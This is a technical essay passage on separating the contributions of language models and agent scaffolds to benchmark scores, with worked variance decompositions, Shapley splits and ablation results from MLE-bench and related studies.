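Here σ is the standard deviation between runs (1.5 points in their typical case) and δ is the true gap. With n runs of each agent, an experiment has an 80% chance of finding the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs per cell as detecting a simple gap of the same size. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it includes the noise of four cells instead of two.

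More runs on the same tasks do not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tasks in their study to see how much the results depended on them. They compared the best scaffold with the runner-up for each of the 20 combinations of a model and a type of task, and the lead was clearly above zero in only two.

More tasks, in turn, do not remove the uncertainty about scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* treats the tested scaffolds as a sample from a larger population and asks how well a benchmark would rank the models across that population. Its reliability score runs from 0 to 1:

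reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×task / n_tasks + V_model×scaffold / n_scaffolds + V_rest / (n_tasks × n_scaffolds))

Each V is a variance. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but the third shrinks only when scaffolds are added. On nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard, most of which used two scaffolds, the reliability for ranking models was between 0.148 and 0.841. An unlimited number of similar tasks would raise these values by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. In the same data, the reliability for ranking complete systems was 0.935 or above. A 2 × 2 grid can therefore measure four model-scaffold pairs precisely and still be a weak basis for a general claim about the two models.

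### A worked example: three scaffolds on MLE-bench

The paper on MARS, the Google system whose search favours faster programs, includes one of the few crossed comparisons of research agents on the whole of MLE-bench. Chen and colleagues paired MARS, AIDE and AIRA-dojo (an open-source research scaffold separate from AIRA2) with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, and ran each pair three times. Every run had the standard 24 hours per competition, the same type of graphics processor and 12 processor cores, and none used an external knowledge base or parallel searches.

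These are the medal rates in percent, with the standard error over the three runs:

| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Average | Scaffold effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 2.5 | 27.75 | −8.38 |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4 ± 1.2 | 37.8 ± 2.5 | 31.10 | −5.03 |
| MARS | 43.1 ± 1.6 | 56.0 ± 1.5 | 49.55 | +13.42 |
| Average | 30.20 | 42.07 | 36.13 | |
| Model effect | −5.93 | +5.93 | | |

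The calculation goes as follows, using the average of each cell and setting the noise aside for the moment:

1. The grand mean is 36.13. Subtracting it from the column averages gives the model effects, and subtracting it from the row averages gives the scaffold effects.
2. For AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effects predict 36.13 − 5.93 − 8.38 = 21.82. The actual rate was 23.1, so the interaction is +1.28. In the same column it is −0.77 for AIRA-dojo and −0.52 for MARS. The Gemini 3 Pro column has the same values with the signs reversed.
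3. SS_model = 3 × (5.93² + 5.93²) = 211.
4. SS_scaffold = 2 × (8.38² + 5.03² + 13.42²) = 551.
5. SS_interaction = 2 × (1.28² + 0.77² + 0.52²) = 5.
6. The total is 767, so the scaffold's share is 72%, the model's 28% and the interaction's 0.7%.

We can use the standard errors to include noise in the breakdown. With three runs per cell, a cell's squared deviations sum to six times its squared standard error, which gives SS_noise = 113 for the whole grid. The other sums of squares must be multiplied by three because each cell represents three runs. The shares become 68% for the scaffold, 26% for the model, 5% for noise and 0.6% for the interaction. Noise alone would produce an SS_interaction of about 19 on this scale, and the observed value is 15, so the grid provides no evidence that either model works especially well with one of these scaffolds.

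The runs in a typical cell have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. By the formula above, three runs per cell can detect a gap of about 7 points, and detecting a 5-point gap would take six. MARS's lead of 18 points or more over both rivals is far beyond the noise, but AIRA-dojo's lead of 1.3 points over AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small for three runs to detect. The 18 passes over the benchmark were already allowed 32,400 hours of processor time, and doubling the runs would double that.

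The calculation cannot correct for two weaknesses in the comparison. Chen and colleagues designed MARS for this kind of task and also ran the rival scaffolds, so they had more opportunity and reason to get the best out of MARS. They also held time and hardware equal, but not spending. A 24-hour run cost $60.50 with MARS and $39.00 with AIRA-dojo. Extra spending doesn't explain the whole lead, since a four-hour version of MARS cost $9.60 and still won medals in 28.4% of attempts. MARS also looks up candidate types of predictive model on the web before it starts. In a crossed design, all of these differences count as part of the scaffold effect.

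Adding numbers from the public leaderboard to the grid would be a mistake. Famou-Agent, for example, has a medal rate of 43.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost the same as MARS. But it had 64 processor cores and an expert knowledge base, so its row would mix the effect of the scaffold with the effect of those resources. The grid also omits the MARS+ result of 62.7%, because that version used two faster graphics processors and ran two searches in parallel.

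### The share depends on what is in the grid

Removing MARS from the table leaves a valid 2 × 2 grid with AIDE and AIRA-dojo. The scaffold's share drops from 72% to 8%, and the model's rises from 28% to 89%. Other reasonable choices also change the result. The rows below all come from the same set of runs and leave out noise:

| Grid and measure | Scaffold | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
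| All three scaffolds, medal rate | 72% | 28% | 0.7% |
| Without MARS, medal rate | 8% | 89% | 3% |
| Without AIRA-dojo, medal rate | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| All three, share of attempts above the median entrant | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| All three, medal rate on the 22 easiest competitions | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| All three, medal rate on the 38 medium ones | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| All three, medal rate on the 15 hardest | 78% | 17% | 5% |

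Removing MARS from the grid barely changed the gap between the two models, with Gemini 3 Pro's average lead falling from 11.9 points to 11.4. The model's share tripled because the remaining scaffolds' scores differed much less from one another. A share therefore depends on the particular models, scaffolds, tasks and measure in the grid. The gaps in points are more stable and should be reported beside any percentage.

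The comparison is also narrow because the two models come from successive generations of one family. Adding a much weaker third model would probably have raised the model's share.

On the easiest competitions, Gemini 3 Pro's advantage over the older model is 16.6 points in AIDE and 6.0 in MARS. On the medium ones, it is 7.9 points in AIDE and 19.3 in MARS. These interactions between model and scaffold point in opposite directions and nearly cancel in the full benchmark. MARS may gain less on the easy tasks because it already wins most of the available medals there with the older model. The standard errors on these subsets are large, so the pattern is only suggestive.

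Larger studies also find that the scaffold's effect depends on the task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied a similar decomposition to 60,112 yes-or-no outcomes of safety tests. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about 3.2 times as large as the average effect of the scaffold. In the leaderboard data of *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, there is an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A new scaffold can thus change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its total score about the same.

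The medical study is the most complete example. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 tasks, which makes 8,025 runs of single tasks. They calculated the shares separately for four types of task:

| Type of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
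| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Work in a web browser | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

Noise is high for the data workflows because the agents rarely succeed at them, so a few lucky runs account for much of the variation. The low scaffold shares are compatible with the 72% from MLE-bench because the medical study compares general-purpose products such as Codex and Claude Code across five quite different models, while the MLE-bench grid compares specialised search systems across two related models.

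Some researchers reduce such a grid to one ratio. They calculate the variance across scaffolds for each model and average it, do the same across models for each scaffold, and divide the first average by the second. Wang and colleagues prove that this equals

(SS_scaffold + SS_interaction) / (SS_model + SS_interaction)

when the sums use the average of each cell. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the scaffold's main effect is larger than the model's. It is just as sensitive to the choice of entries. For the facts-in-histories tasks it is 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with three of them. The MLE-bench grid gives 2.6 with MARS and 0.12 without it, and Zhang and colleagues report 7.8 for a grid of coding agents.

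### Dividing a gain in points

Often the practical question is about one particular improvement. The weakest pair in the MLE-bench grid, AIDE with Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a medal rate of 23.1%, and the strongest, MARS with Gemini 3 Pro, has 56.0%. The gain is 32.9 points, and there are two ways to get from one pair to the other:

| Order of changes | Credit to the model | Credit to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
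| Model first, then scaffold | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Scaffold first, then model | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| Average of the two | 11.1 | 21.8 |

Averaged over all orders, the scaffold accounts for about 66% of this gain and the model for 34%. Game theorists call this kind of average a Shapley value.

The two orders differ by 3.6 points. These points appear only when both changes are present, and each order attributes all of them to the change made second. Averaging the orders splits them equally between the two changes. No measurement supports an equal split, but it does little harm here because 3.6 is small compared with 32.9.

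Averaging the two orders is more misleading in the coding grid. Going from DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym to Devstral-2 in nano-agent gains 29.1 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 0.5 points and the scaffold for 28.6. If the scaffold changes first, it accounts for −3.0 points and the model for 32.1. The averages, 16.3 points for the model and 12.8 for the scaffold, look balanced, although neither change achieved close to its share alone. When the two orders differ this much, the accurate description is that the gain needed both changes.

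The scaffold's share also depends on whether it is measured in points or in variation. In the four cells that contain AIDE and MARS, the scaffold accounts for 66% of the gain in points but 79% of the variation. Its contribution in points is about twice the model's, and squaring makes it almost four times as large. An author can therefore make the scaffold look more important by reporting its share of variation, so any claim about a "share" should say which kind it is.

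### When the grid has gaps

Most leaderboards lack results for many model-scaffold pairs because developers submit only the pairs they have built. The usual remedy is to assume that model and scaffold do not interact, and to predict the missing results from the existing ones. Suppose the result for MARS with Gemini 3 Pro were missing. Gemini 3 Pro scores an average of 11.35 points more than the older model in the other two scaffolds. Adding that gain to the older model's 43.1% in MARS gives a prediction of about 54.5%, close to the actual 56.0%. The same method was off by more than 31 points for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym.

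Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built a more careful version of this method from item response theory, which test designers use to score exams like the SAT. Each model m has an ability θ_m, each scaffold s has an ability θ_s, and each task j has a difficulty β_j. The chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m + θ_s − β_j))

If the two abilities add up to the difficulty of the task, the chance of success is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%. Because the formula works task by task, it can combine leaderboards with different tasks, as long as they share some models or scaffolds. Only differences between abilities are meaningful, because adding a constant to every model's ability and subtracting it from every scaffold's leaves the predictions unchanged.

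Ge and colleagues tested the formula on pairs that were not in its data, though both members of each pair appeared there separately. They measured the probability that the formula gives a successful attempt a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, this was 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a simple rule that uses only each task's average success rate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, it was 0.923, compared with 0.839 for the simple rule.

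These results show that the formula is useful for prediction, but they are weak evidence that the abilities of model and scaffold add together. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum with the larger of the two abilities, accuracy on held-out results from SWE-bench Verified dropped only from 0.939 to 0.937. Using the smaller one worked equally well. The three rules describe very different relationships between model and scaffold, but their accuracies are too close to give much evidence for one over the others.

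Ge and colleagues also compared their estimated model abilities with a fixed-scaffold experiment. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 team had run every model in the same scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues estimated abilities from those runs alone and again from all the data, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of r = 0.974. This supports the ranking of models, but the two sets are not independent because the full data include the Terminus 2 runs. The full data contain 112 model-scaffold pairs for 38 models, an average of just under three scaffolds per model, so the Terminus 2 runs make up about a third of the pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest that the small number of scaffolds per model may explain the very high correlation.

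The estimates of scaffold ability are much less certain. In the analysis that combined four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. If a scaffold appears with just one model, its estimated ability includes everything the model's ability doesn't explain, such as luck and any interaction between the two. If that model also appears nowhere else, the data determine only the sum of the two abilities, and the statistical assumptions determine the split. Ge and colleagues found that scaffolds seen once with a strong model tended to get high abilities, so a ranking of scaffolds from such data partly reflects which models their developers chose.

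Before fitting a statistical model of this kind, a researcher can draw every AI model and every scaffold as a dot and join each model to the scaffolds it has been tested with. If the drawing has separate pieces, no statistical method can compare models in different pieces from the data alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* warns that the software may still produce a number for such a comparison by relying on its prior assumptions.

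Estimating the effects of five models and five scaffolds together requires scores from at least nine of the 25 model-scaffold cells. With exactly nine, the additive formula fits the average scores perfectly even if it is wrong. Each additional cell provides one check on the formula, so a researcher with a limited budget should choose cells that complete a 2 × 2 square around the pairs of interest. For MLE-bench this may require new runs, since Ge and colleagues list it among the benchmarks without public task-by-task results.

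Ge and colleagues caution that the additive assumption could also fail as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds, as DeepSWE-preview's developers did with R2E-Gym.

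## Removing one built-in decision, or handing it to the model

A crossed grid compares whole scaffolds, so it can't show which of a scaffold's decisions raised the score. In the MLE-bench grid, MARS beat AIDE by 20 points with the older Gemini model and by almost 24 with the newer one, but the two scaffolds differ in several decisions. A developer who wanted the same gain wouldn't know which to copy, and a forecaster couldn't tell whether a model could make any of them unaided. To find out, a researcher has to change one decision and keep the rest of the scaffold the same.

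### Two tests for a single decision

A delete test takes the decision out of the scaffold. A hand-over test keeps the decision but lets the model make it in place of the code. Let H be the original scaffold, H₀ the same scaffold without the rule, and H_M the same scaffold with the model deciding. Then, for a model M:

- delete effect = S(M, H) − S(M, H₀)
- hand-over effect = S(M, H_M) − S(M, H)

AIDE's code, for example, has the model improve the best program so far. A delete test might start every new program from scratch instead. A hand-over test would show the model the earlier programs with their scores and let it choose which one to build on. If the score drops ten points in the delete test, building on earlier work is worth ten points on that benchmark. That result doesn't show whether the model could have chosen a good program to build on, because the model makes no such choice in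 either the original workflow or the delete test. Only the hand-over test measures how well the model itself integrates earlier results.

A hand-over effect near zero can mean either that the model decides as well as the code does or that the decision hardly matters on these tasks. Running the delete test too can distinguish the two cases. If deleting the decision lowers the score by ten points and handing it to the model doesn't change it, the decision matters and the model makes it as well as the code does.

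A study that deletes a built-in decision also needs to state what replaces it, since something still has to happen at that point in the run. "No search policy" could mean picking a program at random, using the latest one or starting afresh, and each would have a different effect. Deleting a prompt instruction that no code enforces leaves the choice to the model, so it is also a hand-over. Papers tend to report all of these as "ablations", so readers have to check what replaced the missing part.

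### A stopping rule inside the first MLE-bench results

The original MLE-bench experiments show how a single decision can hide in a comparison of whole scaffolds. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in AIDE and in two general-purpose agent loops: OpenHands, a platform for software agents, and MLAB, the agent from an earlier benchmark called MLAgentBench. These are the percentages of attempts that reached each level, with standard errors for the medals:

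| Scaffold | Valid submission | Above the median entrant | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 54.9 | 14.4 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| OpenHands | 52.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 ± 1.4 |
| MLAB | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |

All three agents had instructions to keep improving their scores for the full 24 hours. But OpenHands and MLAB let the model end the run, and it tended to do so early, sometimes within the first few minutes. AIDE's code instead kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or the run reached a cap on the number of programs.

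Part of the gap must come from that difference, but the results don't show how much. OpenHands made valid submissions nearly as often as AIDE, but about 8% of them won medals, compared with 16% of AIDE's. An agent that submits its first working program and stops would produce this pattern. But GPT-4o in AIDE won many of its medals in the first couple of hours, so an agent that stopped after three hours would lose far fewer medals than one that stopped after five minutes. The scaffolds also differed in other ways. MLAB often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window, and AIDE's developers had designed it for Kaggle competitions.

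Chan and colleagues had already rewritten the description of MLAB's "Final Answer" tool to tell the agent not to use it until it had exhausted every way of improving its solution, but MLAB still tended to stop early. A cleaner test would be to run OpenHands twice, once unchanged and once with code that rejects any attempt to finish before the 24 hours are over.

OpenAI's team also changed AIDE for this benchmark. Their version treats a program as broken if it writes no submission file, and it considers whether that file is valid when it picks the final result. It also always repairs before it improves, up to a depth of 20 repairs, whereas the original decides this at random. The 8.7% therefore comes from AIDE with these added decisions.

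The same experiments varied the model only inside AIDE, where medal rates ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 16.9% for o1-preview. They covered six of the twelve combinations of model and scaffold (one model in all three scaffolds, and the other three only in AIDE), so they can't show whether o1-preview would also have quit early in OpenHands. Even the AIDE results don't fully isolate the model's effect, because GPT-4o read the programs' output in all of them, whichever model wrote the code.

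*MLE-World* describes AIDE as the reference scaffold of MLE-bench and the base of most later machine-learning engineering agents. Many later experiments therefore add built-in decisions to AIDE or remove them.

### AIRA2: agent loops in place of fixed operators

The paper on AIRA2, Meta's hybrid of coded search and agent loops, comes closest to a planned test of handing a built-in decision to the model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared the full system, in which the model runs each revision itself, with a version whose fixed operators each call the model once. Both versions keep the same coded search around the revisions.

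The researchers also removed other parts one at a time, and they ran the full system with a newer model. The tests cover 30 MLE-bench competitions (5 of low complexity, 20 medium and 5 high). The table gives the mean percentile rank with its standard error, and in brackets the change from the full system:

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, Gemini 3.0 Pro, 8 GPUs | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
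| Fixed operators | 54.4 ± 3.7 (−5.5) | 68.6 ± 3.6 (−3.2) | 73.7 ± 3.6 (−2.3) |
| No evolution | 54.7 ± 3.6 (−5.2) | 64.0 ± 3.5 (−7.8) | 65.2 ± 3.5 (−10.8) |
| No hidden evaluation | 43.4 ± 3.8 (−16.5) | 56.8 ± 4.2 (−15.0) | 56.3 ± 4.3 (−19.7) |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 ± 3.6 (−3.0) | 71.2 ± 3.4 (−0.6) | 76.5 ± 3.4 (+0.5) |
| 1 GPU | 41.3 ± 3.9 (−18.6) | 56.8 ± 3.8 (−15.0) | 63.5 ± 3.8 (−12.5) |
| Full system, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 ± 3.5 (+11.8) | 81.5 ± 3.2 (+9.7) | 83.1 ± 3.2 (+7.1) |

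Handing the steps of a revision to the model added 5.5 points at 3 hours, 3.2 at 24 and 2.3 at 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that fixed operators are inefficient but don't put a hard limit on the score. The coded search passes a fixed operator's error messages to the next attempt, and with enough attempts the system reaches nearly the same score. The researchers expect agent loops to matter more in work that involves browsing the web or using other software, which these tests didn't include.

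Combining the two standard errors in the usual way gives a gain of 3.2 ± 5.0 points at 24 hours, so there may be no real gain. This probably overstates the uncertainty. The published errors match what one would get by treating the 90 runs (30 competitions, three times each) as independent, so they include the differences between easy and hard competitions. Both versions faced the same competitions, so comparing them competition by competition would remove much of that variation. The experiment also controls for hours and GPUs but not for the number of model calls, and an agent loop may make many calls where a fixed operator makes one.

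The newer Gemini brought a larger gain than the agent loops did at every time limit. Hidden evaluation was worth more than either.

Removing hidden evaluation also hands scoring to the model, because the agents then choose their own validation data and report their own scores, as they do in AIDE. This lowered performance by 15 points or more, whereas giving the model control over repair seems to have helped a little. Without hidden evaluation, the system also stopped improving after 24 hours.

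Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noise. An agent that draws new validation data each time will sometimes get a lucky split, and the search then builds on a program that only looked good. They also tested a rival explanation, that the search gradually overfits to the data that guide it. If it did, choosing the final program on those data should give much worse results than choosing it on unseen data, but the difference was marginal. Hidden evaluation combines a fixed split, hidden labels and separate data for the final choice. The separate data seem to contribute little, but the test doesn't distinguish the effect of the fixed split from that of the hidden labels. It also reveals little about how a model would manage its own evaluation if it could remeasure suspicious scores, because the search continued to rank programs by the scores the agents reported.

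The paper is inconsistent about the size of this effect. Its text, referring to a plotted curve, gives 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, while the scores in its main table differ by 15.0 and 19.7. Removing hidden evaluation has the largest effect of any removal at 72 hours in both sets of figures. At 24 hours, it ties with removing seven GPUs according to the table and ranks second according to the text.

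The number of runs also varies between versions. The protocol would give 90 for each, but the medal rates are all fractions of 101 for the version without hidden evaluation and of 85 for the version without evolution. Some competitions must therefore count more heavily in one version than in another. This could hardly produce a 15-point gap, but it could matter for a 3-point gap.

### Iteration in the 4,000-run component study

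*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a much larger set of removals and additions. The researchers built one modular agent whose parts they could switch on and off. In its basic form, a single agent reads the task, writes a program, runs it, looks at the result and revises, for up to ten rounds. It can also retrieve documentation and solutions to similar problems. They tested 16 configurations on the 75 MLE-bench competitions and on K-LIVE, a set of 25 Kaggle competitions that were still open or never close. Every run used DeepSeek-V3.2, one GPU and a limit of 24 hours.

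| Configuration | MLE-bench | K-LIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one agent, ten rounds | 52.4 | 81.3 |
| One round only | 18.7 | 47.2 |
| Work divided among several agents | 44.1 | 72.8 |
| Memory added | 53.8 | 82.1 |
| Planning added | 53.1 | 81.9 |
| Retrieval removed | 41.2 | – |
| Several agents, memory and planning | 43.1 | 71.2 |
| "All components" | 38.7 | 67.4 |

Removing iteration lowered the score by 33.7 points, far more than any other change. According to the conference summary, iteration mostly protects against the buggy first drafts that language models tend to write. Memory and planning had no statistically significant effect.

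Dividing the work among three agents made the results worse. An "Explorer" analyzed the data, a "Builder" wrote the training code and an "Evaluator" checked it, with structured messages between them. The share of failed runs rose from 10.3% to 18.0%, and the most common cause was poor coordination, with agents producing incompatible outputs, misreading one another or getting stuck in loops. Dividing the work also lowered the score by about nine points with three or five rounds, so it didn't make up for having fewer attempts. The researchers tested only this one division of roles. Handing the decision to the model, by letting it choose whether to call in a second agent and for what, might work better.

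The 33.7 points combine the effects of feedback and of doing about eight times as much work. One round used 2.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at a cost of $0.42, while ten rounds used 17.6 million at $3.52. Separating the two effects would have required a third configuration, in which the agent writes ten independent programs and submits the one with the best validation score.

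AIRA2's version without evolution comes close to that control. It keeps all eight GPUs and the full time, but after every submission each worker starts over with no information from earlier attempts. At 24 hours, this version scored 7.8 points lower than the full system. Its agents still debug their programs within an attempt, so the drop reflects only the loss of information passed from one finished attempt to the next, and the two studies use different scales. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the 33.7 points would remain if the agent made ten independent attempts.

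Some of the smaller differences in the table are hard to trust. According to their descriptions, the "all components" configuration and the one in the row above it both add planning, memory and several agents to the baseline. Yet their MLE-bench scores differ by 4.4 points, six times the apparent effect of planning. Either the descriptions leave out a difference between the two, or effects of this size can arise by chance.

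It is also unclear what the MLE-bench column measures. The methods section gives percentile rank as the measure for all runs, but a table of other agents' results in the same paper uses medal rates for MLE-bench. In either case, 52.4 is not comparable with ordinary MLE-bench scores, because the benchmark's rules forbid agents from viewing other people's solutions and this agent can retrieve similar ones.

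### The same editor and runner for every search

A third approach lies between swapping scaffolds and removing parts. For FML-bench, Zou and colleagues replaced the code editors and experiment runners of six research agents with shared ones. The shared framework also scores the programs, hides the test data, stops every run after 100 experiments and submits the program with the best validation score. With these steps the same for every agent, the agents still differ in their prompts, in what they pass from one experiment to the next, and in when they repair, branch or go back.

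All six agents used GPT-5.4 on 18 research tasks, such as making a classifier more robust or protecting the privacy of training data. Each task starts from working code, and the score is the improvement over that code as a share of the metric's full range:

improvement = max(0, (p_agent − p_baseline) / |p_best − p_worst|)

If accuracy can run from 0 to 1 and the agent raises it from 0.60 to 0.75, the improvement is 0.15. These are the averages over three runs of every task:

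| Agent | Search | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy, keeps only strict improvements | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search from the best program | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolving population | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of experiments | 0.132 |
| AIRA-dojo | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

The agents with the most elaborate search and the simplest search scored equally well. This is good evidence that complexity alone doesn't raise the score, at least when all agents share the same editor. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their results may underestimate what an agent can do in its original form, because they removed native editors and other subsystems.

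The averages are equal, but the results on individual tasks differ widely. On a task about learning image features without labels, the AI Scientist v2 improved the baseline by 0.113 and Autoresearch by 0.003. On a privacy task, Autoresearch reached 0.575 and the AI Scientist v2 0.482, while three of the other agents stayed below 0.04. A few tasks like these dominate the averages. The privacy task alone accounts for about three quarters of Autoresearch's lead over OpenEvolve. The privacy task and a continual learning task together account for about 70% of the gap between the two versions of the AI Scientist. A different selection of tasks could easily change the ranking.

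Zou and colleagues suspected that greedy search does well where many small changes help and stalls where few do. To test this, they built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts as an exact copy of the greedy agent. If a set number of steps brings no improvement, it switches permanently to developing several of its best programs in turn. AdaptiveSearch scored 0.208.

This comparison comes close to isolating one decision, what to do when progress stops. Adding the rule raised the score by 0.016 over plain greedy search. However, the researchers designed the agent after seeing the other agents' results on these 18 tasks and then tested it on the same tasks, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new ones. AdaptiveSearch also replaces a fixed policy with one that reacts to the scores, but code still determines when to switch, not GPT-5.4. A test of handing this decision to the model would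 show it the record of recent experiments and ask whether to continue or branch out.

FML-bench also came close to testing the effect of handing a decision to the model. Autoresearch gives the model written instructions for deciding what to keep or discard, but Zou and colleagues replaced these with code, so they have results only for the version where code decides.

### Variety of ideas, and a prompt that suppressed it

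A scaffold can also influence decisions it leaves to the model, such as which kinds of solution to try. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) examines how varied an agent's first ideas are. The study uses 11,000 runs on the 75 MLE-bench tasks, which took 264,000 GPU-hours. The runs cover six models in two versions of AIRA-dojo, one with greedy search and one with Monte Carlo tree search.

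For each run of the benchmark, they noted the type of predictive model in the agent's opening drafts, up to five per task, and calculated the entropy of the distribution:

entropy = −Σ p_i × log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of drafts that use type i. The entropy is 3 bits when drafts are spread evenly over eight types and 4 bits when they are spread evenly over sixteen. Entropy and medal rate had a correlation of 0.57.

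The scaffold affected the variety of ideas even when the language model was the same. With OpenAI's o3, two types of model made up 70% of the opening drafts in AIDE, while in the greedy version of AIRA-dojo it took four types to reach 68%.

The correlation doesn't show that variety causes success, because better models may both vary their ideas more and win more medals. Three of the six models, OpenAI's o3 and the two gpt-oss models, had more varied ideas and more medals than the other three. FML-bench, where every run used the same model, found almost no correlation (0.012) between the number of distinct families of solutions an agent visited and its improvement. This only partly contradicts the earlier result, because the first study measured variety in the opening plans and FML-bench measured it in the code of a whole run.

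Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. AIRA-dojo normally encourages variety in three ways: its prompts include the model's earlier drafts, call for a simple idea first and more complex ones later, and mention diversity. For the low-variety version, the researchers removed the complexity instructions and the mention of diversity, and told the model to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts. They ran DeepSeek R1 ten times on each of the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with greedy search and from 47.0% to 38.6% with Monte Carlo tree search.

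About half of that drop came from two competitions on normalizing text. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to train T5, a language model from Google, and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they had other drafts to rely on. Variety here mainly protected against ideas the agent couldn't carry out, and a model with stronger coding skills might need less variety.

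The experiment also compares encouragement with discouragement, but the same paper tests the absence of both in an appendix on sampling temperature. There, the researchers removed all three mechanisms from the greedy version and didn't ask for similar ideas. DeepSeek R1's medal rate was 45% at the recommended temperature and between 44% and 46% at the others, practically the same as with the mechanisms in place. This test removes a built-in decision and, because two of the three mechanisms were only prompts, also largely hands it to the model. The 7 to 8 points therefore measure the harm of a bad instruction and shouldn't be credited to the scaffold's diversity mechanisms.

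### Why the effects of single removals don't add up

It is tempting to add the effects of several deletions and call the total the scaffold's contribution. This works only if the parts don't depend on one another. For a scaffold with two rules, A and B, the sum of the two delete effects exceeds the effect of deleting both by

S(A and B) − S(A only) − S(B only) + S(neither)

If either of two checks is enough to catch an invalid submission, deleting one doesn't lower the score, because the other still works. Testing each deletion separately would therefore make both look useless, even though deleting both could ruin the score. If two rules work only together, deleting either one removes the benefit of both, so adding the two losses counts that benefit twice.

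AIRA2's evolution and its extra GPUs may be an example of the second kind. At 72 hours, AIRA2 scores 65.2 without evolution and 63.5 with one GPU instead of eight. Eight GPUs without evolution therefore did only slightly better than one GPU with it, so the extra GPUs may help much less when the workers can't build on one another's results. If the two effects simply added, a run with one GPU and no evolution would score 52.7. That run would settle the question, but it isn't among the published versions.

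In another case, the effects of separate removals add up to roughly the full gap between two agents. AIRA-dojo, the predecessor of AIRA2, has fixed operators, one GPU and self-reported scores. With the same Gemini 3.0 model, it reached a percentile rank of 39.5 at 24 hours, 32.3 points below AIRA2. The drops from removing the three corresponding features of AIRA2 add up to 33.2 points. The match could be a coincidence, because AIRA-dojo also has its own search policy and prompts.

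The effects in the component study add up less neatly. Separately, using several agents lowered the score by 8.3 points, while memory raised it by 1.4 and planning by 0.7. These effects sum to a loss of 6.2 points, but the three together lowered the score by 9.3. The "all components" version lost 13.7 points.

The only complete solution is to test every combination. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt to evaluate one's own work after each step). Each further component doubles the number, so the nine integration decisions would need 512. Liu made this feasible by using short question-answering and arithmetic tasks, mostly with small models, so the results are a weak guide to research agents, but they do show what can go wrong. On HotpotQA, a set of questions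 that require combining facts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.193 with tools and reflection. When structured reasoning was already present, adding reflection raised the score from 0.215 to 0.220. A researcher would therefore find reflection harmful or harmless depending on which components the agent already had.

Even so, a sum of five separate effects explained 92% of the variation in scores among the 32 combinations on HotpotQA, and tools accounted for most of that variation. Adding terms for pairs of components made predictions for left-out combinations worse. Liu's results suggest that a sum can predict the overall score well and still be wrong about whether a component with a small effect helps or hurts.

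*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a system in which the model controls the search and has a memory of lessons and a tool for running Python. Removing either the memory or the tool made results worse, but which removal hurt more depended on the task. Memory mattered more when the agent was improving prompts, because that work requires reading long records of earlier runs and the agent easily loses its findings between rounds. A plain format for the memory (what worked, what didn't, what to try next) did about as well as detailed instructions for each task. The detailed instructions sometimes made the notes rigid and the results worse.

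### The missing second model

The component study and FML-bench each used a single model, so they can't show how much of a score comes from the model or whether their findings would hold for another one. In Liu's tests, adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the score by 0.072 in a single run with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by the same amount with the 70-billion-parameter version. With Claude Haiku 4.5, every tested configuration, from one component to five, scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so a test that removed components from an agent using that model would have found that nothing beyond the tools mattered.

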